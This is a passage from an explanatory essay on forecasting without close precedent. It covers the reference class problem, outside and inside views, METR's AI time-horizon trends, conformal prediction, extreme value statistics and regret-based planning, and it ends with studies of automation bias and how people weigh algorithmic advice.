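A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

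One reply is that 4,242 families are too few to learn from so many variables. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a model on records of millions of Danes and forecast early deaths better than older methods did. That shows more data can help forecast a different outcome, but not how well anyone could forecast a particular teenager's grades. Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed members of 40 of the families. They separated errors that a larger sample could reduce from errors that no method could remove with the available data, because the survey had missed something or an important event happened after age nine.

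A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and half have a 10% risk, and a model correctly identifies each family's risk. Its R² is only about 0.03, because even most high-risk families aren't evicted. Yet a charity that can help only half the families could use the forecast to reach five-sixths of those who would otherwise lose their homes. The same forecast would be a terrible basis for refusing someone a lease.

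### The rule of three

A record with no failures doesn't prove that a model is safe. Suppose the manager counts a miss of more than 30 arrivals as a failure, and the model hasn't had one in 100 Mondays. If the true failure rate is p and the Mondays are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^100. A model that fails on 3% of Mondays would therefore have about a 4.8% chance, or roughly one in twenty, of showing no failures.

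Statisticians turn this into the rule of three: after n independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an estimate rather than an upper limit, puts the chance of a failure on the next Monday at 1/102, or about 1%. But to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the manager would need about 3,000 Mondays in a row without a failure, or 58 years.

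Cases that tend to succeed or fail together provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 100 Mondays fell within ten flu waves, and the model either works or fails for a whole wave, she has only ten independent cases and the upper limit is about 26%. The rule also applies only to conditions like those in the record. If a neighbouring hospital was closed on just two of the 100 Mondays, the limit for such days is about 78%. If it was open on all 100, the record sets no limit for days when it is closed.

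## Forecasting when there is no close precedent

Suppose the hospital across town, which was open on all 100 Mondays in the manager's record, has just closed for good. Her records then contain no precedent for next Monday, but hospitals have closed in other towns, and neighbouring hospitals there kept records too.

### The reference class problem

The manager finds 20 such closures. Only two involved a hospital as large as the one across town, so she has to decide whether to use all 20 or just those two. Hájek describes the general problem in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. People can classify an event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within a class. Hájek argues that the other interpretations of probability have their own versions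 of it, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a degree of belief.

The manager would therefore still have to decide which closures should shape her estimate, even if she called it a personal belief. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a doctor who wants a probability for one patient has to decide which objective considerations count.

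A narrower class can give a worse estimate. Suppose the number of extra arrivals after a closure varies between towns with a standard deviation of 20, and the true average for closures in general is 10 lower than for large hospitals. If the manager estimates the large-hospital average from the two large closures, her expected squared error is 20²/2 = 200. If she uses all 20 closures, the error is 10² + 20²/20 = 120, so the broader class gives the better estimate even though it is less relevant. With four large closures, the narrow class's error would fall to 100, and it would become the better choice. In practice, she doesn't know that the difference is 10, and two cases are too few to estimate it well.

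A lender with 100,000 loans is in a better position than the manager, who has only one closure to forecast, because the lender can test which groupings of borrowers give the best forecasts. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many predictions made at once, though they can't solve it for an individual prediction.

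### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters call an estimate from a reference class the outside view. The inside view starts from the causes at work in the case itself.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells a story in favour of the outside view in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He was on a team writing a school textbook, and its members estimated that they would finish in about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the expert couldn't think of one that had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had known the base rate but had still estimated about two years, like everyone else.

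People who plan a project by listing the steps they can foresee tend to leave out illnesses, quarrels and lost funding. A base rate includes the delays these cause, even if nobody can name them in advance, but it includes only the causes that operated in the past cases. If all 20 towns had a walk-in clinic that absorbed some of the closed hospital's patients, and the manager's town has none, their average will be too low for her, and more records from towns with clinics won't correct it.

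She can use both the outside and inside views. Suppose arrivals rose by 15% on average after the other closures. The outside view would then raise the usual 140 to 161. But the closed hospital treated 90 people on a typical Monday, and two-thirds of them live closer to her hospital than to any other, so the inside view adds 60 and suggests 200. The gap of 39 is a reason to find out where patients in the other towns went. If she still can't explain it, she can weight each estimate by the inverse of its expected squared error. If the typical errors are 20 for the outside view and 30 for the inside view, and they are uncorrelated, the weights are 1/400 and 1/900 and the combined forecast is 173.

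### Uncertainty without probabilities

The 30 in that calculation is a guess, and several writers have argued that people shouldn't present such guesses as measurements. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning about a symmetrical object such as a die or by counting cases, as a fire insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. Knight thought most business decisions involved uncertainty and that profit was the reward for making them. If everybody could calculate the odds, competition would turn the possible losses into an ordinary cost, like an insurance premium.

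Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) is about events that lie outside normal expectations, have huge effects and seem explicable afterward. His best argument concerns quantities whose average depends heavily on rare, enormous values. Suppose the chance that a yearly loss exceeds x is x^(−1.2), for any x above 1. The average loss is 6. Only 1% of losses exceed 46, but they contribute 46% of that average. A 50-year record has a 61% chance of containing none of these losses, and such a record typically averages a little over 3. An analyst who has that record will probably estimate the average loss at about half its true value and find no sign of the error in the data.

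John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, argue in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that a probability can also distract people from working out what is going on. They discuss meetings in 2011 at which Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from about 30% to 95%. Obama said the odds were fifty-fifty. Kay and King think these numbers gave him little help. He had to decide whether to act without knowing who lived there, and a good decision depended on a plan that would be tolerable if bin Laden didn't.

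### The case for rough probabilities

Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner discuss the same meetings in *Superforecasting* (2015) and draw nearly the opposite lesson. Most of the advisers' estimates were well above 50%, so treating the question as a coin toss would have ignored the evidence they had. A president might launch a raid at 75% and hold off at 30%, so he needs to know roughly which it is, and a phrase like "a serious possibility" could mean either.

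They base their position on forecasters' accuracy scores. Tetlock ran a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as whether a country would leave the euro. Many of these questions had no close precedent, yet some volunteers were consistently more accurate than others from year to year, which would be very unlikely if their probabilities were arbitrary. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) later rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the coarse categories that intelligence analysts use. This made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained information.

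These results cover questions with clear answers, mostly within a year. Tetlock found in earlier research that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. A yes-or-no question also leaves out how bad the event will be. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of a loss above 46 can be perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is the same whether the loss is 50 or 5,000. Taleb and Tetlock wrote a paper in 2013 about this difference between forecasting whether something happens and being exposed to its size. Someone with a good tournament record is therefore worth listening to about whether a hospital will close, but that record is a weak reason to let her set the size of a reserve fund.

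### Simple rules in unstable conditions

For unstable conditions with scarce data, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer instead recommends simple rules that estimate little or nothing from the past. He was one of the researchers behind the flu rule that repeated the latest weekly figure and beat Google Flu Trends.

His favourite example comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method that computes the best mix of assets from their average returns, their variances and how they move together. With 25 assets, the method requires estimating 25 averages and 325 variances and covariances, each with some error. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues (2009) compared 14 methods of this type with splitting the money equally, and none was consistently better on new data. They calculated that, with 25 assets, the basic method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data from an unchanging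 market to beat the equal split.

As with the 20 closures, a somewhat biased estimate can be better than one that varies widely from sample to sample. Choosing the more stable estimate protects against estimation errors, but not against the first surprise.

### A trend in AI progress

People often fall back on a trend when they have no comparable case, and recent AI progress offers an unusually well-documented example. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time that skilled people need for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

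chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They found that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in late February 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) used an enlarged set of tasks to estimate its horizon at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If horizons doubled every 207 days, as the trend implies, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of 60 × 2^(346/207) minutes, or about 3.2 hours, but METR measured about 12 hours.

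The confidence interval for the doubling time gives a range of only 2.7 to 4.2 hours, which doesn't come close to covering the difference. Kwa and colleagues had warned that their interval reflected the limited number of tasks and models, but that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from whether the tasks resembled real work.

The individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, then lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes in March 2026 after fixing a mistake in its statistical model. METR (2026) also found that leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the result to 7 hours 11 minutes. Adjusting for errors in the human times as well lowered it to between 5 and 6 hours, depending on the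 curve. Even the lowest of these estimates, 5 hours 9 minutes, is well above 3.2 hours.

An unlikely combination of errors could still reconcile the numbers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon would be near the top of its interval, the doubling time near the bottom of its interval, and Opus 4.6's true horizon near its lower limit. This is unlikely because the errors are correlated. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, the estimates for both models will be too high. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

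So progress probably did speed up. Whether a forecaster could have known depends on which past she extended.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 2024 only | 143 days | 5.4 hours |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 14.8 hours |

The impressive-looking last row relies on a doubling time that METR calculated from models released during 2025 and published in January 2026, so using it for a forecast made in February 2025 would be leakage. The 143-day figure comes from Kwa and colleagues' paper and would have been a defensible choice in spring 2025, though it rested on very few models. Choosing a window for a trend is another form of the reference class problem, in which the long window has more data but the short one is more relevant.

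Kwa and colleagues also took an inside view. They expected that training models to act as agents, and later using AI in AI research, would probably speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic had removed most of the useful evidence from the public version.

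Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI models than tasks taking 30 minutes. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their criticism doesn't make the rise from 1 hour to 12 hours less significant, because that rise is outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

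### Trends that overshot

AI trends can also fall short of expectations, as growth in computing power did. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Their largest example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017. If the trend had continued for the 31 months to May 2020, when OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3, the largest runs would have used about 550 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, which was among the largest runs of its day, used about twice as much.

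Outsiders estimated that training GPT-3 cost several million dollars, so a run on the trend line would have cost over a billion. In 2018 no one could have calculated that limit on spending from the computation figures alone, but anyone who looked at research budgets could have suspected it. Amodei and Hernandez had cautioned that past trends can't show how long a trend will continue.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's trend are now overshooting too. Using OpenAI's data on its own research work, he finds that the length of task its AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR extrapolations or the scenario *AI 2027* implied. This counts against using the benchmark trend to forecast real work, though the data covers only four months at one company and doesn't show that METR mismeasured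 its own tasks.

METR's newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe fast progress that is becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the gains were on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

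Closely related series can also grow at very different rates. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the time horizons of models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning and found a doubling time of 373 days, compared with 182 for METR's series. At those rates, time horizons would grow about fourfold in two years in the first series and sixteenfold in METR's. The tasks differed as well, so the ban on written reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

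Long-range forecasts depend even more on assumptions that the data barely constrain. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) discusses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which each doubling of the horizon can be easier or harder than the one before. Changing only the parameter that controls this moves the forecast arrival of an AI system that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. A few more months of data won't settle which value is right, as with the infection curves, where the early counts fitted both exponential and logistic growth.

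### Conformal prediction

The manager can't tell from a single number, such as 140 arrivals, how far off the forecast might be. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which builds such a range from a model's past errors.

Suppose the manager has saved the errors from 99 real Monday forecasts. She ignores their signs and sorts them from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 22. Her 90% interval around a forecast of 140 is then 118 to 162. If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest past error, so the interval contains the outcome with 90% probability. This doesn't depend on the errors following a bell curve or on the model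 being any good, since a bad model gets a wide interval.

For n past errors, ordered from smallest to largest, and a permitted miss rate α, the rule is to take the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 99.9% interval from 99 errors would need the 100th error, which doesn't exist, so the only interval with that guarantee contains every possible number.

The 90% is an average over all kinds of Monday. If one Monday in ten falls in a holiday week, the interval could contain 95% of outcomes on ordinary Mondays and only 45% on holiday ones and still reach 90% overall. The 90% is also an average over the records she might have had. If Mondays are independent of one another, her interval will usually contain between about 83% and 95% of outcomes in the long run.

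The closure breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose the errors used to follow a bell curve centered on zero, and arrivals now average 40 more than the model forecasts. The same interval will contain the outcome on only about 9% of Mondays, but the software will still label it a 90% interval.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021) proposed a version that adapts. After each forecast, it changes the miss rate used to calculate the next interval:

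α(next) = α(now) + γ · (0.1 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.05, every miss lowers α by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and every success raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row lower α from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next interval then contains every number.

Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of misses approaches 10% however the data change. Over T forecasts, the total change in α equals γ times the difference between 0.1·T and the number of misses. But α must stay between −0.05 and 1.05, because it rises after every hit and falls after every miss, and the interval contains everything when α is below 0 and is empty when α is above 1. Starting from 0.1, α can therefore change by at most 0.95 in total, so the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 0.95/(0.05·T), or 19/T. After a year of Mondays, the difference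 could still be 37 percentage points. The bound takes 950 Mondays, more than 18 years, to fall to 2 points. In practice the method usually adapts much faster than the bound requires, but it adapts after misses, so it gives no warning of the first Monday after the closure.

A forecaster's average accuracy over many weeks can also be useless for judging the forecast in any particular week. A forecaster who gives an interval containing every number for nine weeks and an empty interval in the tenth is right exactly 90% of the time.

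Rina Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) developed a different method that does give a bound for the next case. They weight each past error, usually giving recent ones more weight, and prove that the range contains the outcome with a probability of at least 90% minus a penalty. The penalty is the sum, over all past cases, of each case's weight times how much the data's distribution would change if that case and the new one swapped places. If 20% of the weight lies on Mondays from before a complete change, and the rest on Mondays just like the next one, the guarantee is at least 70%. The manager can choose the weights, but the penalty also depends on how much the world has changed, which she can't learn from her old errors. In the week of the closure, she has no past Mondays from after the change to give weight to.

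### Extreme value statistics

Engineers who design dams and cooling systems need to know about events more extreme than any in their records. Extreme value statistics rests on a theorem about the maximum of a large number of observations. Under fairly general conditions, if the distribution of such maxima settles into any stable shape at all, it belongs to a single family. For the hottest day of the year, the chance that it stays at or below x is

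F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The parameter μ sets the location, σ the spread, and ξ the shape of the upper tail. If ξ is negative, as analysts usually find for temperature, the distribution has an upper bound at μ + σ/|ξ|, and anything hotter has a probability of zero.

Small errors in ξ matter enormously. Suppose two analysts agree that μ is 32°C and σ is 2°C, and differ only on ξ.

| | ξ = −0.25 | ξ = −0.1 |
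|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 40°C | 52°C |
| Years above 36°C, out of 50 | 3 | 5 |
| Yearly chance of exceeding 41°C | 0 | 1 in 400 |

Fifty years of data can hardly distinguish three hot years from five, yet the analysts disagree about whether 41°C is possible.

At the end of June 2021, a heatwave struck the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6°C, while Canada's record before that week had been 45.0°C. Sjoukje Philip, Sarah Kew and colleagues (2022) fitted a statistical distribution to the region's hottest day in each earlier year and let it shift upward with global temperature. The 2021 heat was above the distribution's upper bound, so by that calculation it couldn't have happened, even in the warmer climate.

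When Philip and colleagues included 2021 in the data, the same method estimated that such a heatwave occurs roughly once in 1,000 years, with very wide uncertainty. Neither figure is satisfactory, because researchers analysed this region only after it had extraordinary heat. Including the event tends to make it look too common, and excluding it tends to make it look too rare. Philip and colleagues offered two explanations for the heatwave. The region may have had very bad luck, or dry soil and unusual air circulation may have reinforced each other in a way that doesn't appear in the earlier data. If dry soil has started to amplify heat there, the old and new years have different distributions and the theorem doesn't apply.

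Yet weather services forecast the record heat several days ahead. They had measurements of the atmosphere that week and equations for how it would develop, whereas the fitted curve used one number per year. Someone deciding whether to open cooling centres on Monday should have followed the weather forecast. A builder choosing a cooling system for the next 40 years has to decide before any such forecast is available.

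### Decisions that need no single forecast

The builder could treat the fitted bound as a rough guide and add a safety margin, installing equipment that works at 45°C where the bound is 40°C. The right margin depends on what a failure would cost and how much more expensive it would be to enlarge the system later, so the data don't determine it.

The hospital manager can compare her plans under several scenarios. Suppose each place she staffs beyond 140 costs 1 unit and each patient she has no staff for costs 3. She can also keep 60 places on call for 0.2 each, plus 1.2 for each one she uses. The table gives the total cost of each plan.

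| Plan | 140 arrive | 170 arrive | 200 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for 140 | 0 | 90 | 180 |
| Staff for 170 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Staff for 200 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Staff for 140, with 60 on call | 12 | 48 | 84 |

Calling people in is never the cheapest plan, but it never costs more than 24 units above the cheapest. Every other plan costs at least 60 units more than the cheapest in some scenario. Choosing the plan whose largest extra cost is smallest is called minimising the maximum regret, and it requires no probabilities for the scenarios.

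The rule does require a list of scenarios, and its choice can depend on which ones are included. If the manager adds a disaster with 400 arrivals, the rule will favour heavy staffing every week of the year, however unlikely the disaster is. Rough probabilities are useful here. If she considers only 140 and 200 arrivals, the on-call plan has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of 200 is between about 11% and 67%. She doesn't need to settle whether it is 30% or 50%, so she would choose the same rota whether she shared Kay and King's doubts about precise numbers or accepted Tetlock's defence of rough ones.

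Companies have used scenarios for much larger decisions. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell described futures in which producing countries restricted supply, so its managers had thought about their response before the oil shock of 1973. Scenarios are better for testing a plan than for estimating what will happen, though, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Amos Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a higher probability, although the break could also have happened without an invasion.

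The on-call plan works because the manager can delay part of her decision until Monday morning. Other reversible steps include renting equipment before buying it and hiring on short contracts. These steps usually cost more per unit, so they are worth it only if better information will arrive in time to use it. If nurses need three days' notice, a patient count on Monday morning comes too late to help.

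A forecaster can also decline to give a number. METR partly did so in May 2026, when it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Readers could still learn that the newest model was near or beyond the end of the scale, without relying on a difference between 20 and 40 hours. Declining is harder for the hospital's analyst, because a number is due for the rota by Friday and somebody else will supply one if he doesn't. He can withdraw the model's forecast for the first Mondays after the closure, tell the manager why, and agree with her to use the on-call plan until he has data from enough new Mondays to test the model again.

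## How people weigh a forecast made by an algorithm

Suppose the analyst leaves the model running after the closure, and the manager still sees its forecast every Friday. The manager also has her own estimate, based on the Mondays she has worked and what she has heard about the other hospital. The rota depends on how far she adjusts her estimate towards the model's. Psychologists have measured this adjustment in many experiments. Some of these suggest that people follow machines too readily, and others that people reject them too readily.

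### Weight of advice

In a typical experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees some advice and then gives a final estimate. Researchers calculate

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If someone first estimates 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 70, she has moved 30 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the advice, so she gave it a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it.

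The best weight for the advice depends on how accurate both estimates are. Suppose the manager's and the model's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 for her and 10 for the model. If she gives the model a weight of w, her expected squared error is (1 − w)² · 20² + w² · 10². This is smallest when w = 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8. If the closure then raises the model's standard deviation to 40 while hers stays at 20, the best weight falls to 20²/(20² + 40²) = 0.2. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for several weights.

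| Weight on the model | Before the closure | After the closure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |

A weight of 0.8 on the model was ideal before the closure. A manager who still uses it is now over-relying on the model, and her errors are much larger than if she ignored it. A colleague who always gives the model a weight of 0.2 was under-relying on it before the closure and is now about right. The weight alone therefore doesn't show which of them is making a mistake.

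The best weighting also changes if the two estimates share information. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the manager has studied the same records, the best weight on the model is 100% before the closure and zero after it.

People usually move their estimates only about 30% of the way towards the advice they receive, according to research cited by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They add that moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent. But moving halfway is right only if the person and the adviser are equally accurate, which is often not the case when the adviser is a model.

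The measure can give extreme values when the advice is close to the initial estimate, and it is undefined when the two are equal. Someone who says 78, sees advice of 80 and ends on 84 has a weight of 3. Researchers often change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which hides any deliberate moves away from the advice. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could result from everyone moving halfway or from half the people adopting the advice and half ignoring it.

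### Omission and commission errors

In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automation in aircraft cockpits, described how people use automated aids instead of looking for information themselves. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice despite evidence against it. The manager would make an omission error if she overlooked the closure because her software, which usually marked unusual weeks, hadn't marked this one.

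In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The aid was highly reliable but occasionally wrong, while the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended an action the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

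In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, professional pilots got a false message that an engine was on fire, while other instruments showed that the engine was normal. They shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency as checking an automated system less than one should, usually because other tasks compete for attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people handled two tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. When watching the automation was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

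Some complacency is sensible. If the manager spends an hour checking a model each Friday, she finds a failure every ten hours on average when it fails in one week out of ten, but only every hundred hours when it fails in one week out of a hundred, and she has other work to do. But she will have lost the habit of checking by the week when the closure makes it worthwhile.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that some participants called up all the information that contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, apparently without taking in what they saw. Both experts and novices made these errors.

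Much of the later research was in medicine. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies in 2012. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the review found that clinicians dropped a correct judgement for wrong computer advice at a rate of between 6% and 11%. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an estimate that wrong advice raises the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. This is a relative increase, so an error rate of 20% would become about 25%.

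### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their first experiment, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done on their course. Some participants first watched a statistical model make practice forecasts and saw how each turned out. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

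About two-thirds of the people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Many people rejected the model even after seeing that it was more accurate than they were. They had seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made similar ones.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice and let them revise their guesses. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from previous participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when people forecast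 the chart positions of songs or guessed how attracted one person would be to another.

People who give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 may still be relying on it too little. In the photograph experiment, the advice was the average of many earlier guesses of the man's weight and was off by about a pound, so almost everyone would have done better to adopt it completely. People can therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still not rely on it enough.

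The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, and neither had the two-thirds who chose the model in Dietvorst's experiment. But Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people, while Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose between the model's forecasts and their own. When Logg and colleagues offered a similar choice, the preference for the algorithm shrank.

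Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) suggested that people are averse to algorithms' forecasts in particular partly because they care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but much less about the difference between two bad misses. Suppose a model misses by 10 patients every Monday, while an experienced nurse is exactly right on a third of Mondays and misses by 25 on the others. The nurse's average miss is nearly 17, but someone who mainly wants a chance of being exactly right will prefer her. In a field where even the best model can't be close to perfect, that preference leads people to reject it.

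### Radiologists and pathologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, examined the cockpit question with AI. In the study, 27 radiologists classified mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly.

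| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. But the radiologists didn't also classify the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from wrong suggestions lowering their scores and how much from right ones raising them. If novices had scored 50% unaided, for example, a right suggestion would have raised their score by 30 points and a wrong one would have lowered it by 30.

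Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with a prediction from a real AI system. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The specialists' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 when they had the AI's help. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, a specialist moved from the correct side to the wrong one with the AI, while in 29 a specialist moved from the wrong side to the correct one.

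Time pressure did not change how often the AI overturned a correct classification, which happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But the errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 points instead of 19. In general, the specialists also moved further towards the AI's prediction when they were short of time.

Some of this movement may have had nothing to do with the AI. A specialist who looks at an image again after two weeks will often give a different number anyway, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure that. The formula used for most of the analysis makes the problem worse:

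reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The reliance measure always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't account for the direction of a change. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and moves away from it to 30 still scores 0.17. Moving past the advice to 100 gives a score of 0.75, the same as moving to 70. The average reliance of 0.51 therefore probably overstates somewhat how far the specialists deferred to the AI.

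A regression gave similar results, with a coefficient of 0.55 for the specialist's own first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction. But the image influences the first estimate, the AI's prediction and the final estimate. If a specialist ignored the AI and looked more carefully the second time, her estimate would move towards the truth, and so towards any accurate prediction. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that such regressions are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser share information.

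### Cognitive surrender

Language models give advice on almost any question and explain it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a particular task, such as a calculation, but keeps thinking about the problem.

Shaw and Nave's experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

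People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, people solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because most people get these puzzles wrong without help. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall, although only about half the people saw it. If those who asked for advice would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points, and roughly two-thirds of those who followed a wrong answer would have failed the puzzle anyway. That drop is still large, but it means that far fewer than four in five people abandoned a correct answer.

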